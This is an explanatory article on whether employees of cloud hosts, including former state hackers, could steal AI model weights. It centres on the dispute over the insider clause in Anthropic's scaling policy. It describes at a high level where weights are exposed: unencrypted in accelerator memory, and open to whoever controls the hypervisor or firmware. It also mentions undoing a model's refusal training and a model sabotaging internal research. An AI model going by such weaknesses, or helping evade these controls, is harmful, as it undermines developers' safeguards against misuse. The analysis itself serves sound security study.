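# Former state hackers and other skilled attackers on cloud-provider staff as a threat to hosted AI model weights

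## Who can reach model weights that run in another company's data centre

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. They determine how the model turns a question into an answer, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. The company that trained the model and owns the weights (the developer) often rents the computers that run it from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft (the host). The host's employees look after the buildings, the machines and much of the underlying software. Some of these employees learned their skills by breaking into foreign networks for a government. Security specialists disagree about whether such people could steal the weights of a leading model, whether they or their employers would try, and what would stop them.

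### What the file is worth to a thief

The American research organisation RAND (2024) singled out the weights for protection because nearly everything expensive about making a model goes into them, including computing time, training data and improvements in method. It cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a copy cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief would still need chips and knowledge of the model's architecture, which is its structure before training. RAND thinks the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and that a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

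Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, described the consequences of stolen weights in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Someone who runs a private copy escapes the developer's monitoring and can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. The size of leading models helps the defender a little, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than a transfer of a few pages of design notes.

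### Why the weights lie open, and in so many places

A developer can encrypt the weights while they are stored on a disk. Keeping them encrypted while the model answers is much harder, because the chip has to read them and multiply its input by them for every token it produces. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that when the service starts, the server copies the weights into the memory of an accelerator, the specialised chip that does the multiplying, where they stay unchanged for as long as the service runs. Jain and colleagues judge that encrypting this memory would slow every read too much for a commercial service. The weights therefore stay unencrypted in memory, protected by rules about who may read it. Confidential computing, hardware that shields data from the machine's operator during processing, makes those rules much stricter, but Jain and colleagues say that most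 models answer their users without it.

Serving a model takes more copies of its weights than training does. During training, the weights stay within a few clusters that the developer supervises closely. A finished model has to run wherever there are free chips and customers, so the developer places identical copies in many data centres, often on several kinds of chip. Each site has its own technicians and administrators. The weights change constantly during training but are fixed in the finished model, so someone who captures part of them one day can return for the rest the next.

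The contrast with training is less sharp than Jain and colleagues suggest. Anthropic both trains and runs its Claude models in Amazon's data centres. Serving customers accounted for no more than 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Training, research and internal use made up most of the rest. A host's staff may therefore work near unreleased models, which may be worth more to a thief than those already on sale.

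### The layers between host staff and the weights

The host controls the lowest layer, the building and the machines. It owns the servers, the wiring between their chips and the switches that connect the racks, and it decides who can enter. A technician who replaces a faulty part may get physically closer to the weights than most of the developer's own engineers ever do. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, Hermes, in which researchers rebuilt a neural network without loss by observing the traffic between a server and its accelerator. They did not have to interact with the software that ran the model.

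The layer above the hardware consists of firmware, the small programs built into each component, and the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The host normally runs the hypervisor. The developer receives a virtual machine, or sometimes a whole physical one, and installs its own software for loading the model and answering requests. Jain and colleagues place this serving software on the developer's side of the boundary and the surrounding hardware on the host's. They also place the accelerators' drivers and firmware on the developer's side, which seems to overstate the developer's control. Nevo remarked in 2024 that the firmware of graphics chips usually goes unaudited, and where Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs, the host also designed the chip.

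Jain and colleagues propose scrambling the layout of the weights in memory so that a raw capture is unintelligible. They assume that no attacker has full control of the hypervisor or the firmware, and concede that one who did could defeat the defence. An outsider would find that control hard to gain, but some of a host's engineers already have it.

Most cloud employees never touch a physical machine. They work through management systems that start and stop workloads and keep records of what happened. Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* lists the main ones, including identity and access management, which controls who and what can use each resource, and the logging services that any later investigation depends on. The developer and the host share control of these systems unequally. The developer writes the rules for its own account, such as which of its engineers can open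 the store that holds the weights, but the host builds and operates the system that enforces those rules. The host also decides how much of its own staff's activity the developer can see. Cloud providers have a mixed record on openness. According to the Atlantic Council, they do not comprehensively disclose flaws in their services when customers don't need to take any action to fix them.

From the second of its five security levels upwards, RAND asks developers to keep all encryption keys in a key-management system. Either the host or the developer may run that system. If the host runs it, the host has both the encrypted weights and the keys on its premises. Keeping the keys elsewhere protects the copy of the weights on disk, but does much less for the copy in the chip's memory, because the serving machine must decrypt the weights before it can answer requests.

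All this assumes that the developer runs its own serving software. Hosts also resell models through their own platforms, as Amazon does with Claude on Bedrock. These sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. A host that resells a model may also run the serving software, in which case the developer would control none of the layers directly.

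### Which developers run on whose machines

The problem affects some developers more than others. Google and Meta have the money and credit to buy chips and build their own data centres, while younger companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* explains. Anthropic is the best documented case because it had to describe its contracts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It has signed dozens of these contracts, with partners ranging from Amazon to former cryptocurrency miners.

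The table lists the largest hosts with public figures. Hindustan Times reports the commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its article *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports the one to SpaceX. The figure for two smaller hosts, Nscale and Lambda, comes from a Wall Street Journal report on a draft of the prospectus, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The shareholding figures come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

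| Host | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Trains rival models? | Shares in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | at least $110 billion, to 2036 | yes | 14.7% after the listing |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion, to 2033 | yes | 13.7% after the listing |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | yes | bought shares in the private sale beside the listing |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | yes, through SpaceXAI | not a buyer in that private sale |
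| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion, to 2033 and 2034 | not known for any | not buyers in that private sale |

Anthropic describes the three big cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It warns shareholders that these companies could favor their own models over Claude, as NDTV Profit also reports in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Amazon and Google have a great deal to lose if Anthropic does badly, since their holdings were worth about $159 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Their shares do not give them a say in running Anthropic. Both hold Class N stock, which goes mainly to strategic business partners and carries no votes except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

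Smaller hosts have less of a rival's motive to take the weights, but the Atlantic Council cautions that newer, AI-focused cloud companies may lack the mature security operations of established ones. A developer's weights are only as secure as the weakest site that holds a full copy, so a careful arrangement with Amazon doesn't protect a copy held by a start-up.

Anthropic is also trying to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a report by Fortune, describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which Anthropic leases the computing capacity while outside partners supply the property and power and operate the data centre. Anthropic would then no longer rely on a rival for that capacity, but another company's staff would still be in the building.

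OpenAI's arrangements are less clear. The company still names Microsoft as its main cloud partner, as 최 (2026) reports in *오픈AI, 구글클라우드에도 공급⋯AI 모델 '멀티클라우드' 경쟁*. Microsoft's exclusive right to distribute OpenAI's models ended in April 2026, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads globally and sells GPT-6 Astra models* describes how OpenAI then turned to Amazon's cloud and to Google's, although Google competes with it in AI and search. By November it was also selling through Oracle, according to Haranas (2026) in *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’*. The announcements don't establish which of these companies hold copies of the weights, since a marketplace can take the customer's money and pass the request to machines somewhere else.

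### Three kinds of attacker

People who worry about "the cloud provider" stealing weights often have different thieves in mind, and a defence that works against one may be useless against another.

The lone employee acts against the host's wishes, perhaps out of greed or a grudge. This person has real access and whatever skill they brought to the job, but has to hide the theft from colleagues and the host's security team and keep it out of the host's logs. A manager who persuades two subordinates to help is still in this position, with more help but also more people who might report the theft.

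A recruited or placed employee works for a foreign state, which either recruited them after they were hired or sent them to get the job. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing candidates among the ways to get at weights. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors that impostors might seek jobs with it under false identities and that outsiders might pressure its employees. Those warnings are about Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic does not do the hiring at Amazon or Google. A cloud employee working for a state has the same access as one acting alone and must also hide from the host, but a state can be patient and can supply tools and somewhere to send the weights.

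In a sanctioned operation, executives of the host order the theft or cover for it. The thieves don't have to hide from the host, and they can assign the guards and edit the logs. A rule that two people must approve any access doesn't stop them if both people have the same instructions. They still have to avoid discovery by the developer, the courts, or an honest employee who talks. Sanctioned operations include those done under pressure from the host's own government, if the executives go along with it. RAND mostly leaves that case aside and assumes a foreign state working in secret. It adds that organisations will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations on their own soil.

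A well-known calculation shows how easily these cases are conflated. Nevo asks the head of an AI company to imagine fifty employees who can read the weights, each with a 98 per cent chance of not leaking them. If the fifty act independently, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the power of fifty, or about 36 per cent. Nobody has measured the 98 per cent, which is only an illustration. The remaining 2 per cent covers people who take a bribe, people under extortion and people with a cause. A host could reduce each of these risks, by quite different means, without making the sanctioned operation any less likely.

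### Two phrases that mislead

An attacker is "nation-state-grade" if they can do what a good government hacking team can do, whether or not a government is behind the attack. A former intelligence officer who now works on a cloud company's hypervisor may well qualify, and may be entirely loyal to the new employer. Skill is only part of what makes states dangerous. RAND attributes the most serious state operations to dedicated teams and immense resources, which one person who resigns from an agency does not take along. Any of the three kinds of attacker can have the skill, so knowing that a host employs many former state hackers helps us predict something about how a theft could be carried out, but very little about who would order it.

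"Zero trust" has two meanings that people confuse. In ordinary security work, it describes a network in which every request is checked for who is making it and from what device, even when it comes from inside the company. RAND uses the term this way, and each of its first four security levels requires a higher grade on the scale for zero-trust networks that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes. The term can also describe a relationship between two companies in which the developer's weights stay safe even if the host is hostile. A host can have an excellent zero-trust network while the developer still relies completely on the host being trustworthy, because the host's own staff run the network and write its rules. Someone who says "the provider is zero trust, so its staff cannot get at the weights" is assuming, without argument, that the network protects the weights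 from the people who run it.

### RAND's scales for attackers and defences

RAND ranks attacks by the resources behind them, from amateur attempts (OC1) to the few top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). It ranks defences from SL1 to SL5, and a system at a given level should probably stop attackers at the OC level with the same number. OC3 includes criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. Each OC level includes the capacities of those below it, so a state that has recruited an employee counts as OC4 or OC5, depending on how much effort the state makes.

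RAND wrote the scales for developers to assess their own security, and they fit poorly when the cloud provider is the attacker. SL1 counts the provider's data centre as one of the protections. In the level definitions, the closest match to an operation sanctioned by the provider is industrial espionage, which RAND also puts at OC3, but an ordinary industrial spy does not own the data centre where the weights run.

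## The view that hosted weights are only as safe as the cloud provider

The most pessimistic view of cloud hosting is that a developer's weights can never be safer than the data centres that run them. The fullest statement of this view is *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* by Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. He published it in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's voluntary commitment to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more dangerous.

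1. Anthropic promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams, and this includes any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights run in many ordinary data centres belonging to these companies.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
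5. Anthropic therefore did not keep its promise.

If the four premises are true, the conclusion follows. Their support is very uneven.

### What is on record and what Habryka infers

Anthropic named corporate espionage teams in its policy, which confirms half of the first premise. The other half, that the phrase covers teams inside Anthropic's own hosts, is Habryka's reading. It is a natural one, since other AI developers have the most use for a stolen Claude and all three hosts train rival models.

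The second premise rests mostly on public facts. Amazon and Google sell Claude in many of their regions, and Habryka concluded from this that many of their data centres hold copies of the weights. For Microsoft he had only that day's announcement, and a catalogue listing doesn't prove where the weights are. He also assumed that these data centres are "ordinary", meaning that they lack the precautions of the high-security clouds that hosts run for governments. He doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras there, or access logs that the host could not alter. Even with both, he argued, Anthropic could hardly check that the host was honest about which servers ran the model and what the cameras covered.

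Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) had briefly described what the company required of its partners. They had to match Anthropic's own controls, including multi-factor login, code review by several people, audit logs, penetration tests, protection against insider threats and approval for access to deployed models. Because the partner operates these controls itself, they should hinder a lone employee far more than an operation the partner has approved.

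Nobody has documented the third premise, though it follows fairly directly from the host's ownership of the buildings. It is less clear how many people would have to cooperate and whether they would all keep quiet.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least support. Habryka pointed to a paper by Anthropic on confidential inference, which describes protections that most data centres did not yet have. He took this as a sign that Anthropic's own hosts fell short, but did not demonstrate it on the machines that run Claude. In the discussion that followed, he called his view a best guess, formed over a few dozen hours of thinking about the topic, and said he was not that confident of it.

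Habryka's general claim, that the developer's security is at most as good as the host's, also covers outsiders who break into the host and reach the weights from there. His numbered argument doesn't discuss these outsiders, but in a postscript he said that Microsoft's data centres had a reputation for weaker security than Amazon's or Google's, so a wider range of attackers might now be able to get at Claude. He said he was really not confident of this. A similar worry from Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, prompted him to publish.

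Habryka wanted to know whether the policy constrained Anthropic at all, and was not campaigning for tighter security. He did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, and he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic benefits the world. He suggested that companies may hesitate to spend $100 billion on training a model if rivals can steal it, and that the possibility of theft gives outsiders who worry about a secret model a crude way to inspect it.

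### The promise in version 2.2

The promise was part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of safeguards that Anthropic first applied in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic designed the tier for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. RAND's SL3 is a level on a different scale.

Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope were hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams", "internal employees" and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excluded two groups because it judged that the model would not make them meaningfully more dangerous. The first was state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance by compromising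 insiders. The requirement therefore did not cover employees recruited or placed by such a programme, wherever they worked. The second was about ten non-state actors that have a state's resources or backing and can develop new attacks using zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the maker).

Habryka gave two reasons for not counting Amazon, Google and Microsoft among those ten. The theft he described would need neither a state's backing nor a zero-day, and he thought the list would run well past ten if companies like Amazon and Google counted. His first reason seems mistaken, because Anthropic defined the excluded actors by their capabilities, and a company that could build a zero-day attack still belongs to the group if it chooses an easier one. Anthropic's reason for excluding those actors also applies to a company like Google, which already has its own frontier models. Habryka's second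 reason is better, but it depends on how many companies would qualify, which nobody has counted.

A host with more skilled staff, such as former state hackers, more plausibly falls under the exclusion, so Anthropic's promise was weakest against the hosts most capable of stealing the weights. In the public exchange, though, Anthropic's staff relied on the word "insider" to defend the company and did not use this exclusion.

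### The change of May 2025

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in March 2025, dealt with insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees". Anthropic committed to mitigating "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The exclusion therefore covered only attackers who were both highly skilled and working for a state.

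Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic now promised robust controls only against "basic" insider risk, and excluded both sophisticated and state-compromised insiders. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had standing access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access, and a basic insider as any other insider. The distinction no longer depended on skill, so a former intelligence hacker in the marketing department would have counted as a basic insider.

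Anthropic described the change in its version history as a minor revision to a footnote and gave its reasons in the changelog at the end of the policy. The weapons threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it considered more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick that defeats the model's refusals) than from theft. The second threshold for ASL-3 is a model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher, and Anthropic's main fear there was that the model itself would sabotage work inside the company. Anthropic added that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not change the risk much.

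Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to the exclusion the day after Opus 4 came out. Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" covers or how many of its employees had access to them. On a straightforward reading, he thought, the exclusion covered everyone who could work on the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which might be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that Anthropic could keep out organised criminals without defending against these employees, because criminals usually get in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. Staff would also lose a simple test of their company's security, which is asking themselves how easily they could steal the weights.

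Greenblatt disputed the reasons too. He argued that someone might steal a model for commercial purposes and the copy might then spread to people who want weapons. A model that speeds up AI research would also be worth stealing, and a less careful developer could do a lot of damage with it. ASL-3 also had to be enough until a model reached the next threshold, by which time it would be far more capable than Opus 4. The timing made him suspect that Anthropic had not met the older standard, though he listed ways it could have complied, such as temporary measures too burdensome to keep up. He granted that the risks from Opus 4 were modest and that most other companies had made weaker commitments.

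His criticism was about Anthropic's own employees, but when Habryka wrote in November, the same footnote turned out to matter for other companies' employees too.

### Are a host's employees insiders?

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under Habryka's post that the company extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, including cloud environments. He agreed that an exception for the hosts would have been a violation, but said Anthropic had made none. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka then asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights even with the support of its top executives. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly in private that the May change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

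The private answer is slightly inconsistent with the public one, because someone who believed the controls would stop an executive-backed team would not need to argue that such a team was out of scope.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and later led the rewriting of the policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, made the same point openly. He said the May change put the theft Habryka described outside the policy, and he doubted that hosts have teams for stealing from their partners. He saw people with authorised access as a natural category, whoever employs them, because they pose similar problems for a defender. He cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which he thought supported this wider meaning.

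Habryka called this an extreme stretch of the word "insider". He argued that if a host's executives were insiders, Anthropic could hand unencrypted weights to the chief executives of its competitors, ask them not to use the files, and still comply with its policy. He had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and none had read "insider" as Karnofsky did. He also asked Claude and Google's Gemini, which agreed with him. Their agreement deserves little weight. Gemini claimed that Anthropic had specifically defined insiders as internal employees, but the policy defines only two kinds of insider risk, not "insider" itself.

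Habryka's reading still fits the text better. The footnote is attached to the phrase "internal employees", and Anthropic referred to employees when it justified the May change. A separate clause in the policy requires Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment meet the same criteria. That clause would achieve much less if the partner's most dangerous staff were exempt. Karnofsky could point to ordinary usage among security specialists, and to the footnote, which sorts people by access rather than by employer. Someone in the same discussion posted the results of a search of RAND's report on model weights, which gave him slight support. RAND wrote of "insider threats (e.g., company employees)", so employees may be only one example, but almost everywhere else it mentioned employees alone.

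Habryka thought there was about a 75 per cent chance that a neutral judge would prefer his reading of the policy, but no such judge existed. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic had left the decision to its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy.

### Fifty people or three thousand

The two readings give very different counts of the people Anthropic did not promise to stop. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and the people he had consulted had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders in this group, and that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

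Karnofsky counted people with permission to access the weights, while Habryka counted people who can get at the machines, physically or through a login. Neither had figures from the hosts. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to systems and doesn't mention permission. His measure is better for judging the danger of theft, since a thief acts without permission. It still overstates the danger, because many people who can reach a machine could not get the weights out of it.

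The size of the group matters a great deal when the attacker is a lone employee. Sella Nevo's calculation for leaks can also be applied to theft. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person has a 99.9 per cent chance of never stealing the weights and that everyone acts independently. The chance of no theft is then about 90 per cent with 100 people and about 8 per cent with 2,500. The calculation has little bearing on the sanctioned operation that Habryka described, because an executive chooses the team and its members don't act independently.

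Karnofsky then conceded that he had been associating sophisticated insiders with people who have authorised access to the weights. Even after asking around at Anthropic, he was not sure why the footnote was worded differently. Habryka answered that this made his original argument apply again, because almost nobody who manages a host's data centres would have that access. He was surprised that anyone at Google, Amazon or Microsoft might have it.

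In his last substantial reply, Karnofsky said he considered in scope those partner employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that the decision about scope was not his and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. He also pointed out that Anthropic could still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident. Habryka thought it unlikely that the protection was that good, and the discussion ended there.

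### What the exchange settled

The exchange between Habryka and Karnofsky clarified what the policy meant more than how safe the weights were. By the end, both men accepted that Anthropic had to protect the weights from a host's technicians and data-centre managers who had no permission to use them. An executive would need these people to carry out a theft, so Habryka's first premise largely holds. Karnofsky never reconciled this with his earlier statement that a theft backed by executives was out of scope. He may have thought that some executives had authorised access themselves. Habryka read him that way, but Karnofsky replied in general terms that parts of Habryka's account did not capture his meaning.

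Their priorities were also closer than their argument over wording suggests. Karnofsky's main concern with models of that generation was individual terrorists or small groups, and he did not think theft by a host added much to that risk. Habryka found that reasonable and thought it was fine not to defend against major American competitors for the time being, but he complained that readers could not tell this from the policy. He proposed that Anthropic explicitly exempt the big compute providers, replace the word "insider", or at least define the term. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification in the next version.

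Habryka guessed that a team at a host could extract the weights fairly easily. Karnofsky guessed that people who can log in to the machines but lack authorised access to the weights would find it quite difficult. Both said they were not confident. Clinton was much better placed to know, and his statement that Anthropic made no exceptions for cloud environments is evidence about the controls. But it comes from the company under criticism, and he did not say publicly whether those controls would hold against a hostile host.

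Anthropic replaced the policy they argued over, version 2.2, with a complete rewrite on 24 February 2026 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), and has amended the new policy several times since. The company considered specific lists of required controls too rigid for future models, and preferred to describe the kind of argument a developer should make about its risks. In its announcement of the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic judged that the ASL-3 standard as a whole "did prove feasible". This was the company's own assessment, and under the old policy an outside reviewer was to check about once a year only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether the results were good enough.

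The rewrite also raised the question of how binding the old text had been. Commenting on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Habryka recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a commitment its author can change at any time is not a commitment. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected fundamental changes to a new kind of risk policy, and Habryka acknowledged that Karnofsky, unlike his colleagues, had been clear with him about this from the start.

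A breach of version 2.2, if there was one, is therefore evidence about how far to trust such policies, but not about what Anthropic has committed to since. The second, third and fourth premises do not depend on any policy. If they are true, executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could obtain Claude's weights whatever Anthropic has promised. The fourth, on how hard it is to get weights out of a running machine, is a technical claim that researchers can test.

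## The view that existing controls and incentives are enough for now

Most companies that rent computers from Amazon or Google could not stop a determined host from reading their data. They rely on the host's guards, logs and staff checks, and on how much the host would lose by cheating a customer. Some people think AI developers can reasonably do the same with their weights, at least for now. Dave Kasten made the general case in an online discussion in 2025. Jason Clinton vouched for Anthropic's arrangements, and Holden Karnofsky argued that theft by a host would not make the world much more dangerous.

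### Kasten's case for compensating controls

Kasten wrote on LessWrong about two months before Habryka published his post, under a short comment by Zach Stein-Perlman, another critic of Anthropic. Habryka was already arguing in that thread that a host could probably get at Claude's weights if it really wanted to. As in his later post, he relied on Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, which sets out what a zero-trust relationship between developer and host would require.

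Kasten agreed that hosts often don't offer such a relationship, but said this was already known. It is why the industry has compensating controls, which are safeguards such as monitoring, vetting and two-person approval that make up for a missing technical guarantee. To show that the weights are exposed, a critic therefore has to show more than the missing guarantee, by saying what class of attack would succeed and why the existing controls would not stop it. Kasten thought Habryka had not done any of this analysis, and said he would easily change his mind if someone did.

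He also said that, as he understood the defences, Claude ran inside a locked-down, hardware-protected environment that received decryption keys only when it needed them, and that the buildings' security already accounted for dishonest staff. His account of the hardware protection may be too favourable. Jain and colleagues say that most models answer their users without this kind of protection, known as confidential computing, and Kasten gave no evidence that Claude was an exception.

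Habryka's reply lacked the detail Kasten wanted. Habryka again had in mind a theft by an executive of the host. He said nobody he had talked to in computer security thought data in the memory of a normal cloud data centre would be safe from such a person, although he accepted that someone could build a data centre that kept it safe. He had also heard from one or two Anthropic employees, who were not up to date on the subject and whose reactions did not suggest the company was robust to such a theft. He offered Kasten a bet at two to one on the opinion of an independent expert. He allowed that Anthropic might have set up a new kind of protection at its hosts, unknown to outsiders.

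This is mostly hearsay, and it doesn't identify a control that fails. Habryka hardly needed to identify one for a sanctioned operation, because the host operates most of the controls itself. Kasten's demand is much fairer when the attacker is a lone employee. Anyone who claims that such a person could take the weights should be able to say roughly how, and Habryka did not try to.

Kasten came close to this distinction when he said that the risk would fall substantially if Anthropic made a serious effort to confirm that Amazon's processes guard against insiders, and could be confident that Amazon kept following them. He added, though he thought it probably hurt his own case, that Anthropic should plan for the fact that companies like Amazon and Microsoft employ former state hackers, who used to regard attacks on zero-trust networks as "part of the cost of doing business". Such people might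 get past controls that would stop an ordinary technician.

The two men were partly arguing about different things. Habryka complained that Anthropic had broken a promise, while Kasten wanted to know whether the defences were good enough for the threat. Both could be right if Anthropic promised too much but protected the weights sensibly.

### The classified clouds

Kasten's most concrete evidence was that the same hosts run clouds for the US government's Top Secret data, including data that only specially approved people may see. He presumed that companies trusted with this work have some of the best protection against insiders anywhere. Habryka replied that, as he understood it, Claude's weights run in Amazon's normal data centres, not only in the top-secret ones.

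The answer is a good one, but it doesn't refute the whole argument. The classified work is evidence that hosts know how to vet staff, divide duties and watch people with access, and some of this knowledge may apply to their commercial services. But the strictest precautions apply only at particular sites, so they don't protect copies of the weights held elsewhere.

The government also decides who gets a security clearance, while Anthropic can at most negotiate over who works near its models. The government's main worry about a classified cloud is presumably foreign spies. Its trust in Amazon is therefore better evidence of how Amazon would cope with an employee recruited or placed by spies than of what would happen if Amazon's own executives wanted the data.

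### What Anthropic's assurance is worth

Clinton said that Anthropic extends its ASL-3 protections to every cloud deployment. This is the only direct testimony from someone who knows the arrangements. He opened an account on the forum just to make the statement and asked readers not to expect further replies there.

How reassuring Clinton's claim that ASL-3 covered the clouds should be depends on what ASL-3 security required, and people at Anthropic disagreed about that. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that some had thought the company was trying to stop even skilled technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had thought the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky believed Anthropic probably met this lower bar, even without the limits on outgoing data that had taken up much of its effort. Clinton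 could therefore be right, but a reader who assumed the higher bar would feel much safer than the facts justified.

Outsiders can check very little of this. They can read the policy, see where a host offers Claude and study what Anthropic publishes about its risks. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report devotes about two of its more than 100 pages to model weight security, and includes an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted". The August 2026 report also has an appendix on the subject. Outsiders cannot read the contracts, test the controls or count the host's employees who can access a machine.

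A developer can learn much more in private. It can ask for a contract that lets its staff inspect the sites, gives them the findings of independent auditors and requires the host to report incidents. It can also pay specialists to try to break in. These measures are good at exposing carelessness and can show that a lone employee would face real obstacles. But an audit covers only certain sites over a certain period, and managers who wanted to deceive the auditors would have many opportunities. The developer can claim damages under the contract only if it discovers the theft.

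Publishing the details would weaken security, because anyone who knows what triggers an alarm can try to avoid triggering it. Habryka accepted this. He told Clinton that he remained sceptical with only Clinton's word to go on, but did not press him for details. Still, publication would give the least help to the attackers Habryka had in mind, a host's own executives, because the host already has the details of its cameras, guards and logs. Hosts also publish some of their designs voluntarily, as Amazon does with its claim of "zero operator access" to customers' data.

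A disclosure in August 2026 helps show how far to trust a company's account of its own safeguards. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 as two sets of safeguards, one to make its models harder to use for catastrophic harm and one to protect the weights from theft. The first set included filters to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

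Clinton wrote his reply in the middle of that period. The gap doesn't contradict him, since he was answering a question about cloud hosts and stolen weights. But Anthropic took eleven months to notice a fault in its own systems, which it can see far better than Amazon's data centres. To its credit, Anthropic reported the fault itself. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to. His favourable verdict assumed that the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

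External review could reduce how much the public has to take on Anthropic's word. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. When the rewritten policy first appeared, it required a review only if Anthropic had significantly redacted the report and the model was "highly capable", which GovAI describes as a very high bar. A reviewer with the full text could confirm what Anthropic believes about its hosts, but would also need the hosts' cooperation to confirm that those beliefs are true.

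### Whether self-interest produces good security

Karnofsky saw limited benefit in demanding stronger protection against people with authorised access to the weights. A company has its own reasons to keep that group small and vet its members. Cloud providers have comparable reasons to protect their customers, since a theft would bring legal penalties and lost business.

Recent reporting on OpenAI casts some doubt on the first part of this. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, cites five people familiar with the matter. They say staff warned OpenAI's leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in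 April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI says it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states. One person told the newspaper that an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August. On 13 October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on charges of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and OpenAI cites its recent actions as evidence that its security programme works. The complaints are about technical information in general, and a company that former staff accuse of negligence deserves some benefit of the doubt. But OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to guard its secrets and, if the account is accurate, a stronger one to move fast. A developer short of computing capacity may not demand better security from its cloud providers than it maintains itself.

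### Who becomes more dangerous with a stolen model

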